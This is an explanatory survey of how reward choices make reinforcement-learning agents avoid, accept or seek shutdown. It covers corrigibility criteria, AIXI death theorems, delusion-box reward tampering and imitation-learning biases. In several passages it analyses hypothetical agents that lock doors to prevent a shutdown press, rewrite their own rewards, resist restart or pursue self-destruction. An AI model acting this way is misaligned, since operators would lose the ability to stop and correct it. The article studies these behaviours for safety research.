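# Tuning an AI agent's preference about its own shutdown through reward

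## The shutdown problem and the value an agent puts on stopping

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to choose the actions that bring it the most reward, a number its designers assign to what happens. Reward shapes everything the agent does, including how it responds when people try to switch it off. Can designers make an agent willing to stop by changing only its rewards?

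Researchers have proposed several ways to use reward to tune an agent's preference about being shut down. Some subtract reward for every step the agent runs. Others compensate it for the reward it loses by stopping, make stopping its main goal, or set the rewards so that it is indifferent to how long it runs. All of these methods change how what the agent gets for stopping compares with what it expects from continuing.

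### What a solution has to do

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an agent corrigible if it meets at least four conditions. It tolerates, and preferably helps, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair safety measures such as a shutdown button when they break, or at least reports the breakage. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct or stop the system, even while it modifies itself or builds new systems.

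Shutdown is a crude way to correct a machine, and Soares and colleagues chose it as a small test case for other kinds of correction. They set five requirements for the agent's utility function, which scores outcomes. The function must give the agent a reason to stop when someone presses the shutdown button, but no reason to prevent or cause the press. It must favour creating or starting other agents (subagents) only if they also obey shutdown commands. In all other respects, the agent should pursue its ordinary goal.

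*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) uses a shorter version of the problem, which is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. This version leaves out repairs and subagents, so an agent could satisfy it and still build helpers that ignore the button.

Competence is required because an agent that shuts down as soon as it starts is obedient but useless. Thornley adds that if people can reliably shut down only useless agents, developers may build useful ones anyway. The ban on causing the button to be pressed is more open to dispute. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, drops it, arguing that an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe might do well to encourage its own shutdown. Soares and colleagues kept it because an agent that cannot reach its own button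 might deliberately do harm until someone presses it.

The shutdown problem arises with agents that know about the off switch and can disable it, copy themselves to another server, or talk people out of using it. Weaker systems don't pose this problem. Thornley gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, which does not know that people could switch it off and could not stop them if it did.

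### Why staying on usually pays

An agent that has stopped can do nothing more for its goal. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", and the same goes for curing cancer or calculating the digits of pi. Russell infers that machines will protect their own existence given more or less any definite objective. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, stresses the "more or less", because an agent whose objective is to be off is an exception. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) similarly argues that staying on is useful under a wide range of reward functions, even though the agent doesn't value survival for its own sake.

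Thorstad (2026) points out a gap in this argument in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*: an agent may not pursue something even if it would be useful for one of its goals. Most people could use more money but would not rob a bank, even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other people and the rule of law. Applied to shutdown, the objection is that an agent may have several goals, including respect for human preferences, and whether survival serves them overall depends on what they are and how much each weighs.

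For an agent that maximises reward, this objection is about how two values compare. The reward function already includes all the agent's goals and their weights, and it assigns one value to continuing and another to stopping. The claim that many goals favour staying on then means that the value of continuing is usually higher. Thorstad is right that nothing guarantees this, and a designer who wants an agent willing to shut down can try to choose rewards that make it false.

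### Comparing the shutdown reward with the continuation value

Time runs in steps, and at each step the agent acts and receives a reward. A discount factor, written γ and lying between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards: each further step of delay multiplies a reward's worth by γ. The continuation value, V, is the total discounted reward that the agent expects if it keeps running:

V = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

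Shutdown puts the agent into a terminal state, which it never leaves and where its actions have no effect. The shutdown reward, D, is the value that the reward function assigns to that state. If nobody sets D, it is 0, because the standard mathematics treats an ending as an endless loop through a state that gives zero reward. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) shows that an agent can behave as if shutdown had a reward of 0 even when its design never mentions that value.

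The rule is then short. A reward-maximising agent prefers shutdown when D is greater than V, and prefers to carry on when V is greater than D. ("Prefers" means only that the agent reliably picks the action that leads there.)

An agent that earns a reward of 1 per step for as long as it runs, with a discount factor γ of 0.9, has a continuation value of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. If D is 0, the agent avoids shutdown.

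The agent could also run a little longer and then stop, but with a steady reward r this option never changes whether stopping now is best. Running one more step and then shutting down is worth r + γD, which is more than D exactly when V = r/(1 − γ) is more than D. If rewards vary over time, V has to be the value of the best plan that starts by continuing, including plans that stop later.

In practice an agent may be unable to choose directly whether it is shut down, and may only have some influence over whether people press the button. If the probability of a press is p, the agent's expected value is pD + (1 − p)V, so lowering p by δ raises that value by δ(V − D). Suppose the agent in the example can lock the control-room door and cut the probability of a press from 50% to 20%. Locking the door raises its expected value by 0.3 × 10 = 3, so the agent will give up anything up to 3 in task reward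 to do it.

Soares and colleagues proved a general version of this in a model where the agent acts, the programmers either press the shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. The agent will give up something it values to make the press less likely if the payoff for shutdown is low enough, and to make it more likely if the payoff is high enough.

A designer could instead penalize the agent for locking the door. Soares and colleagues considered penalties for deception, for blocking the button and for building agents without buttons, and found them generally unsatisfactory. A penalty discourages only the actions its wording covers. It doesn't change the gap between V and D, so the agent still gains by finding a route that the wording misses. Soares and colleagues wanted an agent with no incentive to look for such a route, which is why working on V and D directly is appealing.

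Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proves a limit on what reward can do here. The theorem concerns worlds with these features:

- an off action, after which the agent receives 0 for ever;
- catastrophic states that the reward function wrongly scores as positive;
- an action that permanently replaces the agent's rewards with a constant more than twice the largest genuine reward.

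No single reward function, maximised over time, meets all five of Soares and colleagues' demands in every world of this kind. Part of the proof is the rule above: being off is worth 0, so an agent with a positive continuation value refuses shutdown. The other main part is that tampering is worth more to the agent than honest work. In the running example, it would raise V from 10 to more than 20. Nayebi's own design replaces the single reward with five separate scores in strict order of priority, with deference to people first.

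The theorem depends heavily on its assumptions. Fixing the off state at 0 rules out one of the main adjustments that designers have proposed, and assuming that the agent can rewrite its own reward lets it escape almost any scheme that relies on reward. So the result doesn't rule out tuning the shutdown preference by itself, but it is evidence against expecting one reward number to produce the rest of corrigibility as well.

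### Adding a constant and multiplying by one

A reward shift adds the same constant to every reward, and a reward scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive constant. Both resemble a change of units, such as from Celsius to Fahrenheit, but whether they are harmless depends on how they affect D.

| Change to the example | Reward per step | V | D | V − D | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
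| None | 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 | avoids shutdown |
| Subtract 2 from every step | −1 | −10 | 0 | −10 | seeks shutdown |
| Subtract 2 from every step and from the off state for ever | −1 | −10 | −20 | 10 | avoids shutdown |
| Multiply all rewards by 100 | 100 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | avoids shutdown |
| Set D to 5 | 1 | 10 | 5 | 5 | avoids shutdown |
| Set D to 5 and multiply step rewards by 0.4 | 0.4 | 4 | 5 | −1 | seeks shutdown |

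After the subtraction of 2, the agent receives −1 for every step it runs, so its best option is to stop and receive 0. Martin and colleagues prove a similar reversal for an idealised agent when its rewards move from non-negative to negative. In a task that never ends, the same subtraction would not change the agent's preferences, because it would lower the value of every course of action by the same amount, 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20. When the task can end, the reduction depends on when the agent stops, because stopping after five steps avoids the subtraction from the sixth step onwards.

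In *Extending Differential Temporal Difference Methods for Episodic Problems*, De Asis, Elsayed and He (2026) study a way to speed up learning by subtracting the average reward from every reward. They note that in tasks with an ending, subtracting a large enough constant from every reward makes it optimal to finish as fast as possible, while adding one makes it optimal to prolong the task.

Their remedy is to apply the shift in the terminal state too. If designers subtract b from each step, they must also subtract b from each of the endless steps the agent would have spent in the terminal state. Those subtractions total b + γb + γ²b + …, or b/(1 − γ), so designers must give the agent an extra reward of −b/(1 − γ) when it stops. With b at 2 and γ at 0.9, that is −20. V is now −10 and D is −20, so the gap is back at 10 and the agent avoids shutdown exactly as it did at the start. The correction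 grows quickly as γ approaches 1. At a γ of 0.99, subtracting 2 per step requires an extra reward of −200 on stopping.

A designer can easily change an agent's preference about shutdown by accident. The average reward in the running example is 1. If a designer subtracts that average from the reward at each step to speed up learning, but leaves the terminal state unchanged, the step reward and V both become 0, and an agent that used to avoid shutdown becomes indifferent to it.

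Scaling, by contrast, doesn't change which value is larger, because multiplying everything by 100 multiplies V, D and every downside the agent weighs by the same factor. If D is 0, it stays 0 and needs no adjustment.

If designers set D by hand and then scale only the step rewards, they can reverse the agent's preference about shutdown. With D at 5 (for example, a single payment on stopping, or 0.5 per step forever in the off state), the agent avoids shutdown because V is 10. If the designers cut the step rewards to 0.4, V falls to 4, which is less than D, and the agent seeks shutdown. Scaling D by the same factor would reduce it to 2, and the agent would still avoid shutdown. Soares and colleagues make the same observation about utility functions. Rescaling a utility function on its own doesn't change the preferences it represents, but the level of the shutdown payoff matters once designers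 combine it with the utility from ordinary work.

### Averse, indifferent and seeking

Designers therefore have to set the difference V − D. Neither the sign nor the size of the reward determines on its own whether an agent avoids shutdown. For example, an agent that receives a reward of −1 at every step still avoids shutdown if shutdown gives it −20.

When V − D is positive, the agent is shutdown-averse. Thornley defines a shutdown-averse agent as one that reliably tries to prevent the button press when it could instead leave the button alone or try to cause the press. Agents are shutdown-averse by default when D is left at 0 and rewards are mostly positive.

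When V − D is exactly 0, the agent is shutdown-indifferent and gains nothing by influencing the button in either direction. In the example, this happens when D is 5 and each step reward is 0.5. Small changes upset the balance, since a step reward of 0.51 makes the agent averse to shutdown and one of 0.49 makes it seek shutdown. V also changes with the agent's prospects. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that starts out indifferent and then wins the lottery, which gives it a reason to resist shutdown. If its prospects worsened instead, it would have a reason to get itself shut down. A D that designers fix in advance cannot adjust to these changes, so utility indifference recalculates D as the agent runs.

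Thornley distinguishes indifference from what he calls a preferential gap. In both cases the agent prefers neither outcome, but with a preferential gap, a slight improvement to one outcome need not make the agent prefer it. Comparing two numbers cannot produce such a gap, because if the numbers are equal, raising either one creates a preference, and if they are unequal, the agent already has a preference. Proposals that rely on a preferential gap therefore have to produce it another way.

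When V − D is negative, the agent is shutdown-seeking. Some researchers aim for this. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown seeking AI*, argue that shutdown is easier to define as a goal than the plausible alternatives, and that an agent with this goal and access to its own off-button will push it.

That holds for an agent that maximises its reward. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* describes one that confuses reward with value, and so gets some reward just for taking steps towards shutdown. Such an agent might stay on indefinitely, because each step brings reward and shutting down would end that reward.

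## Ideal agents that avoid or seek death depending on the reward range

An agent that earns a reward of 1 per step avoids shutdown, and subtracting 2 from each step's reward makes it seek shutdown. Martin and two colleagues, including Marcus Hutter, proved that something similar happens to AIXI, a mathematical model of a perfectly intelligent reward-maximiser that Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI has no off switch and no rule about dying. Whether it seeks or avoids death depends on an oddity in its probabilities and on the range of numbers its designers use for reward.

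### How AIXI can expect to die

In each cycle, AIXI picks an action and its environment returns a percept (an observation plus a reward). AIXI doesn't know which environment it is in, so it considers every environment whose probabilities a computer program can approximate from below. Each gets a starting weight of 2^−K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it, so simpler environments start with more weight. After each percept, AIXI updates the weights by Bayes' rule. It then takes the action with the highest expected discounted reward under the weighted mixture of environments.

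Some of these programs stop producing percepts. For example, a program might output a thousand percepts and then start a calculation that never finishes. No algorithm can filter out all such programs in advance, because it would have to solve the halting problem (deciding, for any program, whether it ever finishes), which is impossible. AIXI therefore keeps them in the mixture, so its probabilities can add up to less than 1. Suppose that after some action an environment gives probability 0.5 to one percept, 0.3 to a second and 0 to all the others. The remaining 0.2 is not assigned to any percept. Mathematicians call such a distribution a semimeasure, and the missing 0.2 its semimeasure loss, written L.

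Martin and colleagues read L as the chance that the agent dies at that step. AIXI is a rule that turns histories into actions, and every history it acts on ends with a percept. "Death" here means only that no percept arrives, so the rule has no input and the agent never acts again. The definition is very general, since for any sequence of death probabilities there is a semimeasure with exactly those losses.

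A more familiar way to model death is as a terminal state that returns the same percept forever. Theorem 5 shows that the two models are equivalent for a reward-maximiser if the terminal state's reward is 0. The proof takes any environment μ and builds a second one, μ′, by adding a "death percept" with reward 0. At each step the death percept has whatever probability μ loses, and once it occurs it repeats forever, so the probabilities in μ′ add up to 1. Histories in which the agent is alive have the same probabilities and rewards in both environments, and the rewards of 0 after death add nothing to a policy's value. Every policy therefore has the same value in μ and μ′, so the agent behaves the same way in both.

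In the example, if both ordinary percepts carry a reward of 1, the step is worth 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 in μ, and 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8 in μ′. The missing probability therefore acts as a shutdown reward D of 0, even though nobody explicitly gave the agent that reward.

This depends on which formula defines value. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, showed that AIXI's original formula counts only the rewards in histories that continue forever. In their example, one action brings a reward of 1 before the environment ends, and another brings a tiny reward followed by zeros forever. The original formula values the first action at 0, so AIXI picks the second. Martin and colleagues use Leike and Hutter's alternative formula, which also counts the rewards an agent receives before it dies.

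### Two short proofs

The first two behavioural results concern AIμ, a version of the agent that knows the true environment μ from the start. Martin and colleagues assume that at every point at least one action has a value other than 0, since otherwise the agent has nothing to decide.

Suppose an action a′ leads to certain death, so that L = 1. Every percept after a′ then has probability 0, which makes every term in the expected reward 0, so the value of a′ is exactly 0.

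- **Rewards never negative (Theorem 7).** No action can have a value below 0. By assumption at least one action has a value other than 0, which must be positive. That action beats a′, so the agent avoids certain death.
- **Rewards always negative (Theorem 8).** Any action that leaves some chance of another percept has a negative value, because only negative rewards can follow it. The value of a′ is still 0, which is now the best available, so the agent takes a fatal action whenever one exists.

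Theorem 8 requires rewards strictly below 0. If rewards ranged from −1 to 0 inclusive, an agent that could collect 0 at every step would value living and dying equally.

Both theorems deal with certain death. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives an example where death is only a risk, called the "perilous" environment. Action 1 is safe and brings a reward of 1. Action 2 brings a reward of 2, but half the time the environment ends before the reward arrives. Rewards at step t have a weight of 2^−t. Always taking action 1 is worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. An agent that always takes action 2 is still alive at step t with probability 2^−t, so its total is 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3, which is less than 1, so the agent chooses action 1.

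Shifting the rewards in this example changes that choice:

| Change | Action 1 reward | Action 2 reward | Value of always 1 | Value of always 2 | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.67 | safe |
| Subtract 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | either |
| Subtract 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | risky |
| Subtract 3 | −2 | −1 | −2 | −0.33 | risky |
| Subtract 3, and also 3 per step after death | −2 | −1 | −2 | −2.33 | safe |

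The agent starts to risk death once the shift passes 0.5, when both rewards are still positive. So the reward range affects how much risk of death the agent accepts well before it makes death attractive in itself. If the rewards are −1 for action 1 and −2 for action 2, the agent even accepts twice the penalty per step for a chance of dying. It chooses action 2 because always taking it is worth −2/3, while always taking action 1 is worth −1.

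The last row of the table shows that the sign of the rewards matters because AIXI's implicit death reward stays at 0 when the others shift. If designers model death as an explicit state and shift its reward too, the agent's original preference returns, as in any other task that can end.

### What a survivor learns

AIXI doesn't know the true environment, so it can only estimate the chance of death from its mixture. Martin and colleagues call an environment safe if it never loses any probability, and risky otherwise. In a safe computable environment, AIXI's estimate goes to 0 over time (Theorem 9).

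In a risky environment the estimate goes to 0 as well. Every risky environment μ has a safe counterpart, μ_norm, which scales up the percept probabilities at each step so that they add to 1. In the earlier example, 0.5 and 0.3 become 0.625 and 0.375. Whatever percept arrives, μ_norm gave it a higher probability than μ did, so Bayes' rule shifts weight from μ to μ_norm. Each time the agent survives a step with a death risk of L, the ratio of μ's weight to μ_norm's is multiplied by 1 − L, so it can never rise (Theorem 10).

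An agent starts with equal weights on a safe world and a risky one that has a 20% chance of death at each step. If it survives 20 steps, it gives the risky world about 1/87 of the weight it gives the safe one, because its chance of surviving that long in the risky world is about 1 in 87.

According to Theorem 11, AIXI's estimated chance of death, on the actions it actually takes, goes to 0 however dangerous the world is. The proof shows that the squared differences between AIXI's predictions and those of μ_norm, summed over all time, have an expected total of at most K(μ_norm) × ln 2. Because this bound is finite, the differences must go to 0.

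The surviving agent is reasoning correctly, because survival is evidence of safety. But only its own death would favour μ over μ_norm, and it cannot learn from that. Martin and colleagues describe this as an observation selection effect, because AIXI only experiences histories in which it is still alive.

An agent can nevertheless keep believing that an action it has never tried would kill it. In another of their examples, one action is always safe and the other is like jumping off a cliff. With non-negative rewards, AIXI never jumps. As long as it stays on the safe path, it would receive the same percepts whether jumping is fatal or harmless, so those percepts don't change the relative weight it gives the two possibilities. After a million safe steps, it can still believe that jumping is fatal. It becomes sure that it is immortal only by taking risks and surviving them.

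### When a suicidal agent fails to die

Theorems 10 and 11 don't depend on the sign of the rewards, so both should also apply to an agent that is trying to die, though Martin and colleagues don't discuss that case.

For example, an agent that receives −1 per step with a discount factor of 0.9 values carrying on at −10 and death at 0. It has a switch, and it gives a 50% probability to a world where each press has a 90% chance of killing it and 50% to a world where the switch does nothing. Before the first press, it puts its chance of dying at 45%, so it would accept up to about 4.5 in extra penalties to try. If it survives, it puts the odds that the switch does nothing at 10 to 1, and its estimated chance of dying on the next press drops to about 8%. After a second failure, the estimate is below 1%, and another try is worth less than 0.1. If the agent had been certain that a working switch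 always kills, one failure would have convinced it that the switch does nothing.

So the agent would soon give up on a method that had failed. It would probably then turn to untried methods, since it would still believe, as with the cliff, that they might work. If operators disable a suicidal agent's off switch or give it an unreliable one, the next method it tries might do more damage. If the agent ran out of methods, it would start treating death as unavailable and concentrate on losing as little reward as possible. An observer could find that hard to distinguish from ordinary diligent work.

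### Suicide as a safeguard

Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest that suicidal agents could serve as a kind of tripwire. Designers normally have to specify a condition that the agent must not violate, and a clever enough agent may find a way around it. An agent with only negative rewards needs no such condition. As long as it can't end itself, it works to keep its losses small, and it would rank plans that never end the same way as it would with positive rewards. Once it is competent enough to find a way to die, it does so, and therefore never improves itself into a superintelligence.

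They add that a suicidal agent is itself a safety risk, and that giving it a relatively safe way to destroy itself is a significant design challenge. In a later keynote talk, transcribed in *Principled discussion of ASI safety by Marcus Hutter*, Hutter describes an agent with a negative reward range that performs well at subhuman levels and prefers to stop functioning once it is superhuman.

No theorem shows that the stopping point falls there. AIμ knows everything from its first step, so under Theorem 8 it dies at the first opportunity and may do no work. For a real system, the stopping point would depend on how hard it is to die. A warehouse robot could destroy itself by driving down a flight of stairs long before it could do useful work, while a program on well-guarded servers might need dangerous hacking skills to delete itself. Designers would have to make self-destruction harder than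 the useful work but easier than anything catastrophic.

Death in these theorems is also permanent. An agent that engineers switch off and later restart has only paused, and if it expects more negative rewards after the restart, it has a reason to prevent anyone from restarting it. Operators who want to stop a system, correct it and run it again therefore need it to have a milder preference than a desire for death.

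### Whether missing probability means death

Nine years after the original paper, Hutter was no longer committed to its central interpretation. Wyeth and Hutter write that they know of no strong arguments that semimeasure loss tends to coincide with a chance of death. Wyeth repeats the doubt in a short online note, *AIXI with general utility functions*. Wyeth and Hutter instead suggest that a hypothesis with missing probability has stopped making predictions, which leaves the agent totally ignorant of what comes next. The agent then considers every way of spreading the missing probability over possible futures and judges each policy by the worst of them.

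If rewards are non-negative and include 0, the worst possible future gives reward 0 forever, so the agent's values are the same as under the death interpretation. In the perilous environment the lowest reward is 1, so the agent treats the missing probability as a future with reward 1 at every step. This raises the value of always taking action 2 from 2/3 to 4/3, so the agent now gambles.

Wyeth and Hutter don't apply this interpretation to Theorem 8, but the consequence is easy to work out. With negative rewards, the worst future is receiving the lowest possible reward for ever. The agent values an action with L = 1 as if it led to that future, so it has no reason to choose it. A reward shift moves the worst reward along with all the others, so the reward range no longer affects the agent's choices. On this interpretation, AIXI is never suicidal by default. Wyeth and Hutter concede, though,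 that ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming the worst.

The disagreement over what missing probability means matters less for machines with an off switch. If designers model shutdown as an explicit state with a reward of 0, and the agent knows about that state, the proofs of Theorems 7 and 8 hold under any interpretation.

A bigger limit is that nobody can build AIXI, because Leike and Hutter proved that it is not computable. If it were, a program could simulate AIXI and use the simulation to create an environment that gives a reward of 0 as long as the agent does what AIXI would do, and 1 forever once it deviates. AIXI would learn that its own choices earn nothing there and would then have to deviate from itself, which is impossible. Martin and colleagues therefore warn that computable agents may behave differently. A trained system also may not pursue its reward, and *The AIXI perspective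 on AI safety* limits this research to the problems that remain when it does.

### When the agent's code is part of its world

AIXI also doesn't account for what shutdown physically involves. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, because it acts on the world from outside and assumes that nothing in the world can overwrite its policy. It can predict that its observations will stop, but it can't consider that someone might open the machine it runs on and change that policy.

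Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, had already studied agents without that protection. In their version of the AIXI set-up, the agent has a "delusion box", which lets it alter its inputs, including its reward, before they reach it. The environment can also read and rewrite the agent's code.

A reinforcement learner with rewards between 0 and 1 uses the box to give itself a reward of 1 at every step. If honest work brings an average reward of r̄, the agent will use the box once it assigns a probability above 1/(2 − r̄) to the box existing. With an average reward of 0.5, that threshold is two-thirds.

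From then on the agent has nothing more to gain from its task, but it can still lose the box. Ring and Orseau compare this reward learner with a "survival agent", which gets 1 whenever its code is intact and 0 otherwise. They take a simple case in which the learner's code can change in only one way, into a "simpleton" that repeats one action forever and sets the box to output 0. The learner can also still see what is really happening around it, so it can spot threats. Under those conditions its reward is 1 exactly when its code is intact, so the best reward learner behaves exactly like the best survival agent.

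The conditions are narrow, and Ring and Orseau present their results as "statements" with "arguments" more often than as theorems with proofs, but they expect real reward learners with access to such a box to behave similarly. The outcome is stronger than ordinary shutdown aversion, because this agent would not accept any risk to its code to do its task better, whereas an agent that still cares about the task might.

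The result also bears on the proposed suicide safeguard, although Ring and Orseau consider only rewards from 0 to 1. Suppose the rewards run from −1 to 0 instead. An agent that controls its own reward signal would set it to 0 at every step. Continuing would then be worth the same as death, so the agent would have no reason to end itself. If the signal could carry positive numbers, the agent would set it as high as possible and resist shutdown again. Designers could preserve the preference for death by building a channel that can't carry anything above, say, −0.1. This would work only if the agent couldn't replace the channel, and an agent competent enough to destroy itself may well be able to replace it.

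## What positive and negative rewards do to agents that are trained

Martin and colleagues proved that ideal agents avoid death when their rewards are positive and seek it when their rewards are negative. Trained agents start out knowing nothing, try actions more or less at random and repeat whatever brought reward. The sign of the reward affects them too, but engineers have mostly encountered this as a nuisance, in simulated robots that keep falling over or never finish a task.

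### Quitting early and stalling

One training run is called an episode. It ends when the agent finishes, fails or runs out of time. Take a robot in a maze, 30 steps from an exit that pays 20 and 2 steps from a pit that pays nothing. Both end the episode, which otherwise stops after 200 steps. Without discounting, the totals are:

| Reward per step | Walk to the exit | Fall into the pit | Wander until time runs out |
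|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −10 | −2 | −200 |
| 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| +1 | 50 | 2 | 200 |

The agent's best choice is the pit under the penalty and wandering under the bonus. Designers can correct either problem by raising the reward at the exit. With the penalty, a reward of 40 is enough, since the walk is then worth 10, but with the bonus it has to be more than 170.

Training adds a problem that an all-knowing agent doesn't have. A robot that moves at random will fall into the pit many times before it finds the exit. Until it reaches the exit, it has experienced only long walks with large total penalties and quick falls with small ones, so training reinforces falling into the pit. It may settle on the pit even when the exit gives a reward of 40.

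The same arithmetic applies to a language model that loses a little reward for each token (a word or piece of a word) it writes. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, an attempt takes 10,000 tokens for a total penalty of 0.5, and giving up takes 100 tokens for a penalty of 0.005. If the model's chance of success is p, its expected reward is p − 0.5 for trying and −0.005 for giving up, so giving up has the higher expected reward whenever p is below 0.495. A penalty that designers meant to shorten answers therefore also affects which problems are worth attempting.

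An agent can stall even without a bonus for staying alive. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but did not penalize it for riding away, and it rode in circles around its starting point.

### Reward bias in imitation learning

The most detailed evidence comes from adversarial imitation learning, in which an agent learns by copying an expert. A second network, the discriminator, takes the place of a hand-written reward function. It estimates the probability q that each action came from the expert, and a formula turns q into a reward that is higher when the agent acts more like the expert. Once an episode ends, the agent gets 0.

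Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, showed that the usual formulas favour long or short episodes whatever the expert did:

| Reward formula | Sign | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − q) | always positive | prolongs episodes |
| log q | always negative | shortens episodes |
| log q − log(1 − q) | either | shortens episodes early in training |

The last formula can give both positive and negative rewards. But an untrained agent is easy to tell from an expert, so its q is low and its rewards are mostly negative. As a result, agents commonly learn to finish early before they learn to imitate.

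A three-state example shows how a positive formula can give more reward to an agent that takes longer to reach the goal. The expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. A looping agent moves from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again, and then to the goal. A perfect discriminator compares how often each move occurs in the two runs. The move from 1 to 2 makes up half of both runs, so its q is 1/2. The move to the goal makes up half of the expert's run and a quarter of the agent's, so its q is 2/3. The expert never moves back to state 1, so that move has a q of 0 and earns nothing. Using logarithms to base 10, the rewards are about 0.30 for the move from 1 to 2 and 0.48 for the move to the goal. With γ at 0.99, the expert earns about 0.77, while the looping agent earns about 1.06 by taking twice as many moves.

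Kostrikov and colleagues then tested how much of an agent's success came from the reward formula alone. They used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episodes end when it falls. They replaced the discriminator with one that always output 0.5, so every step earned the same positive reward and the agent received no information about the expert. The constant reward was still enough to teach the agent to stay up. It scored around 1,000, about a third of the expert's score, and beat an agent that had copied the demonstrations directly.

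The same positive formula, −log(1 − q), failed on tasks where speed mattered. In one, a simulated robot arm had to reach one of three blocks as fast as possible, and in another it had to push one block next to a second. People supplied the demonstrations through a virtual-reality headset. Even with 600 demonstrations, an agent using this formula completely failed to learn the task.

Kostrikov and colleagues corrected this by giving the terminal state, which they call the absorbing state, a learned reward. They added a marker to the agent's observations to show whether the episode is over, and had the discriminator score the terminal state like any other. Reaching that state then earns reward in tasks that experts finish quickly, but not in tasks where experts stay up and the agent falls. With this change, the agent quickly learned the arm tasks.

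In effect, their method learns the shutdown reward D from demonstrations. D can be sensitive to small errors because an absorbing-state reward of r counts on every step after the end, for a total of γr/(1 − γ). At a γ of 0.99, an error of 0.1 in r changes the value of ending by 9.9. Kostrikov and colleagues found that calculating this total directly was much less stable than letting the agent estimate it step by step. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) notes the practical drawback that the method turns a task with an end into an endless one and requires engineers to add the extra states to each environment.

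None of these robots had an off switch. Their episodes ended only when they fell over or reached a block, so the experiments don't show that an agent that learned to avoid falling would also avoid being switched off.

### Curious agents that avoid dying

Agents can learn to avoid an ending even when it doesn't stop their rewards. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) trained agents in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games, and rewarded them only for surprise, without giving them the game score. A separate network predicted what would happen next, and the agent got more reward when the prediction was further off.

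Burda and colleagues also removed the signal that tells an agent an episode is over, because it reveals too much about how to score well. They report that a reward of +1 for each step alive and 0 on death is enough to get a high score in some games, such as Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks. With negative rewards, an agent tries to end the episode as quickly as possible.

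Without the signal, death in a game only sent the agents back to the start, but they still learned to avoid dying. They had seen the start many times and could predict it well, so going back there offered little surprise. In Breakout, for example, losing the last life replaces a complicated pattern of bricks with the familiar full wall.

For these agents, D was the value of playing again from the beginning, and V was higher because the later stages of a game were less familiar. This suggests that restarting an agent after shutdown doesn't necessarily remove its reason to avoid shutdown, since that depends on how the restart compares with what the agent was doing. A curious agent stuck in a dull part of a game could gain by dying, because the game would restart.

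### When a change of reward leaves the best policy alone

Engineers often add rewards to speed up learning, for example by paying a robot for getting closer to its goal. They usually want the agent to learn the same behaviour as before, only faster. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found a safe way to do this, called potential-based shaping. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds

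γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward whenever the agent moves from s to s′. A step towards a state with a higher potential usually brings a bonus, and a step away brings a penalty. Any other addition may change the best policy unless the designer knows more about the environment.

The method works because the additions cancel. Each state's potential is added when the agent arrives and subtracted when it leaves, leaving only γᴺΦ(last state) − Φ(first state) over an episode of N steps. The bicycle agent could not gain reward by circling, because it would lose the reward for approaching the goal when it moved away again.

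The first state's potential is the same whatever the agent does, but the last state's potential depends on how the episode ends. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example in which one ending gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, while another gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000. After shaping, the first is worth 100 + 10γ to an agent about to enter it and the second is worth 1,000γ, so for any γ above about 0.1 the agent chooses the ending with no reward. Grześ's solution is to set the potential to 0 in whatever state an episode stops, even if a time limit stopped it there.

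Adding a constant c to every reward is a special case of potential-based reward shaping. Müller and Kudenko (2025) point out in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that it is the same as giving every state a potential of c/(γ − 1), where γ is the discount factor. If c is −2 and γ is 0.9, the potential is 20, and shaping adds 0.9 × 20 − 20 = −2 to the reward at each step.

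| Episode length | Total added if the final potential is also 20 | Total added if the final potential is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | −2 | −20 |
| 2 steps | −3.8 | −20 |
| never ends | −20 | −20 |

In the middle column, the agent loses less reward by stopping sooner. In the right-hand column, it loses 20 whatever it does, so the shift no longer affects when it stops. De Asis and colleagues use the same correction to the terminal state.

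Correct shaping therefore can't change a preference about shutdown. Bahrpeyma (2026) explains in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that it lowers the best achievable value of every action in a state by Φ(s). Switching off is one of those actions, so V and D fall by the same amount and the gap between them stays the same. Designers who want to change the gap have to break Grześ's condition deliberately. They may also break it by accident, especially if a network learns the potential during training, because Bahrpeyma warns that nothing then guarantees the potential will be 0 at the end of an episode.

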